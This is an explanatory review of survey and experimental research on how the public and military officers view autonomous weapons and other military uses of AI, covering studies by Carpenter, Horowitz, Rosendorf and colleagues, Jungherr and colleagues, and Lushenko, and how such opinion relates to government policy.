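Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 to check whether the public disliked "killer robots" as much as campaigners claimed. About 55 per cent opposed them (Carpenter 2013, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*). Military personnel, veterans and their families were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed, although some opponents of a ban had said that only the military should make decisions about such weapons.

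A larger poll followed in 2018. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 61 per cent of 18,795 respondents opposed using such weapons in war and 22 per cent supported it. Support was highest in India, at 50 per cent. In Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019), the campaign presented the result as a sign that the public expected governments to act.

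Michael Horowitz doubted that such answers were firm. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he asked a version of Carpenter's question with added context and found that opposition fell when autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. In a talk reported by The Colgate Maroon-News in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he also said that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries are already deploying the technology.

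Carpenter and Horowitz disagree less about the survey numbers than about how to use them. Carpenter set out her objections in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), and Horowitz called her survey "path-breaking" in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Someone may believe torture is wrong and still approve of it in a story about a ticking bomb. A lawyer applying the Martens Clause would want to know what people believe, while a government wondering whether using a weapon would lose it votes would be more interested in their reaction to the story.

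### How error rates change minds

*Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) measured how far particular facts shift opinion. In June 2022, the researchers asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between a drone whose pilot picks the target and one whose software does. Participants said which drone they preferred, some after reading how often each kind had mistaken civilians for insurgents in previous operations.

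| What participants read about mistakes | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Both drones make them equally often | 2.0 times | about 13% |
| The piloted drone makes them slightly more often | 10.2 times | about 61% |
| The piloted drone makes them much more often | 1.2 times (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

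The last three shares are approximate because they are calculated by applying the odds ratios to the 7 per cent baseline. The rise from 7 to 13 per cent suggests that some people assume software makes more mistakes unless told otherwise. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at around 55 per cent for an autonomous drone and 37 per cent for a piloted one.

Fear of mistakes explains only part of the aversion. People who thought the two drones equally risky still tended to prefer the pilot. Roughly a third of participants chose the pilot even after reading that he would endanger many more civilians.

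Rosendorf and his colleagues told one group of participants that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this did not measurably increase the group's willingness to use the autonomous drone. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent said it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to support using it. Sparrow's responsibility gap seems to trouble philosophers more than the public. Participants may also not have believed that the officers would be punished.

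The evidence on dignity is mixed. A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the participants how far they agreed with statements such as "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". Those with stronger concerns about dignity had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set these concerns aside if the drone was more accurate. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to do so, but 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity. Many people evidently feel that something is wrong with automated killing but don't describe it in terms of dignity, as Rosert and Sauer do.

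These samples were all American, and the enemy was a terrorist group, which may have raised approval. For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that the choice of enemy had no significant effect, and that information about the risk of mistakes had similar effects in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

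### Six uses of AI in nine countries

Most of this research concerns autonomous weapons, which are a small part of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a wider range of uses. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people between late January and early March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), with 4 as the midpoint. The first three uses in the table do not directly involve lethal force.

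| Use of AI | Average of the nine countries | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | Finland, 5.04 | China, 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | Britain, 4.94 | China, 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | Britain, 4.71 | China, 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 5.05 | Britain, 4.67 | China, 5.41 |
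| Suggesting options for attack during combat | 4.92 | Britain, 4.45 | China, 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | Britain, 3.89 | Taiwan, 5.06 |

People in all nine countries were least comfortable with the last use, but only the British average fell below the midpoint. Identifying targets for air strikes, which is roughly what Lavender did, scored almost as well as jamming enemy radios. The question did not mention how long an officer would look at each target, or that the software might pick someone by mistake, so the answers do not show approval of what Abraham's sources described.

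The wording probably made the last use sound milder than it could have. It described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield" and didn't mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect stronger objections to an offensive weapon. This was also the only one of the six descriptions that ruled out human intervention, so the drop in support could reflect a reaction to those words as well as a settled view about automation.

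Respondents also agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. On the seven-point scale, average agreement ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet Germans rated the automatic defence system 4.15 on average, which is slight approval. Some may have pictured a gun that shoots down missiles. Others may think that a commander who switches the system on has exercised enough control, which is close to the American government's position.

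### What predicts support

Jungherr and colleagues averaged the six ratings into an index and tested which other beliefs were associated with a high score. They compared three explanations: people might judge military AI as they judge AI in general, as a question of machines killing people, or as a form of military power.

General views of AI were by far the best predictor of scores on the index. Other things being equal, someone two points higher on the scale of AI's benefits to society scored about 0.9 points higher on the index. Someone two points more hawkish, meaning readier to accept military force, scored about a third of a point higher. Opposition in principle to lethal autonomy made practically no difference to the index. For the automatic defence system alone, the link between this opposition and lower ratings was about eight times as strong as for the index, but still only a quarter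 as strong as the link with AI's perceived benefits.

Jungherr and colleagues conclude that experience with "smart toasters" may matter more to opinion than fear of killer robots. This conclusion goes beyond their data, because they measured people's beliefs about AI's benefits, not their experience with it. One of those beliefs was that AI will help governments plan and manage crises, which is close to some military uses. Part of the strong link between these beliefs and opinions of military AI may therefore come from asking similar questions about both.

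Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but such people were slightly more supportive. A rise of one point in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.1 on the index of support. The researchers suggest that some respondents may reason, as governments do in a security dilemma, that if AI is dangerous and rivals will have it, their own country needs it too. Or respondents who call AI both risky and beneficial may just be saying that it is important.

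Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. A few such people in each country could produce a weak positive link between almost any two scales. This might also help explain why respondents with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, another result the researchers had not expected. Varying the direction of the survey questions, or telling randomly chosen respondents that a rival was developing the same system, could help separate these explanations.

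Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, so two people from the same country typically differed far more than the average Finn and the average American. Support tended to be higher among Finns, Germans, Italians and Spaniards who distrusted Russia, and among Britons and Americans who trusted the United States.

In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People who opposed lethal autonomy more strongly were more likely to leave all six questions unanswered, so the averages in the table may overstate acceptance a little. Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, and their conclusions about predictors held when they left out the people who had answered none of the six questions. Their sample includes no country in Africa or Latin America, nor does it include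 Ukraine, Russia or Israel, whose citizens have seen much more of these weapons.

### What makes officers trust AI

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, uses conjoint experiments to study how much soldiers trust the AI systems they have to use. Participants judge imaginary systems whose features the researcher varies at random. If officers trust systems with a human supervisor more on average, supervision must be the reason, because the other features do not differ systematically.

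In October 2023, Lushenko ran an experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who may become generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical features, operational results and oversight. In *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute article about battlefield AI, he describes varying nine attributes, including how the armed forces use a system, what it achieves and who oversees it. The Australian National University (ANU, 2026) summarises his research as showing that service members' trust depends on the type of mission, the system's precision and the degree of control.

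CryptoRank's news summary *US military shaping the future of warfare* reports that officers' trust in AI varied with their moral beliefs and education, with whether a person or a machine had oversight, and with the level at which the armed forces used it. That level might be tactical, such as choosing which vehicle to strike, or strategic, such as deciding whether to widen a war. A defence ministry therefore cannot assume that officers who trust AI to find vehicles will also trust it in a crisis.

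Lushenko and other researchers describe a "trust paradox", in which people endorse AI systems they do not fully trust, because they see benefits and expect a human to supervise. This attitude is reasonable only if the supervisor has the time and information to catch mistakes.

The paradox also makes surveys of soldiers hard to interpret. An officer may tell a researcher that he distrusts a program and still accept its recommendations when he is tired and his commander wants more targets. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI in war. The West Point experiment is better evidence on that point than what officers say they would do, because it recorded how cadets used advice.

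According to ANU's summary, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) finds that dehumanisation can either raise or lower public support. The paper quotes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' warning that remote weapons reduce people "to data points". Campaigners expect that thought to repel the public, so the finding raises a difficulty for them too.

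### From survey answers to government policy

Participants in an experiment learn a weapon's error rate as a fact, whereas citizens in a real war hear competing claims, as they did about Lavender. A government that wanted to use Rosendorf's finding would have to persuade voters to trust its figures. Participants also see no victims. Photographs of families killed by an autonomous drone could turn opinion against the weapon even if its overall record were better than a pilot's, much as photographs of landmine victims helped the campaign against landmines.

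Small differences in wording also limit comparisons over time. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. In 2026, Chinese respondents gave the automatic defence system an average of 4.98 out of 7. Opinion may have shifted after years of news about drones in Ukraine, but the earlier question was about weapons that choose and attack targets in war and the later one was about defence, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from events and how much from wording.

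Even a reliable measure of public opinion would not show that governments respond to it. Horowitz said in his talk that research links public opinion to foreign policy, but the evidence on autonomous weapons does not fit this well. Brazil's public was among the most favourable to these weapons in the 2018 poll, with 36 per cent in support and 46 per cent opposed, yet its government helped to propose treaty negotiations in 2026. In Britain, 21 per cent were in support and 54 per cent opposed, but The Guardian listed the British government among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. The comparison is rough because the poll was eight years old by then and did not ask about a treaty. Many voters may also care too little about the subject for it to affect how they vote.

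Researchers could test the link more directly by randomly varying the poll results they show politicians. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo did this with members of the Israeli parliament in a 2020 study, and found that the members were more willing to use military force when they read that the public favoured it. A similar experiment could ask legislators whether they would approve an autonomous weapon, or vote for a treaty, after reading that most of their voters opposed such weapons.
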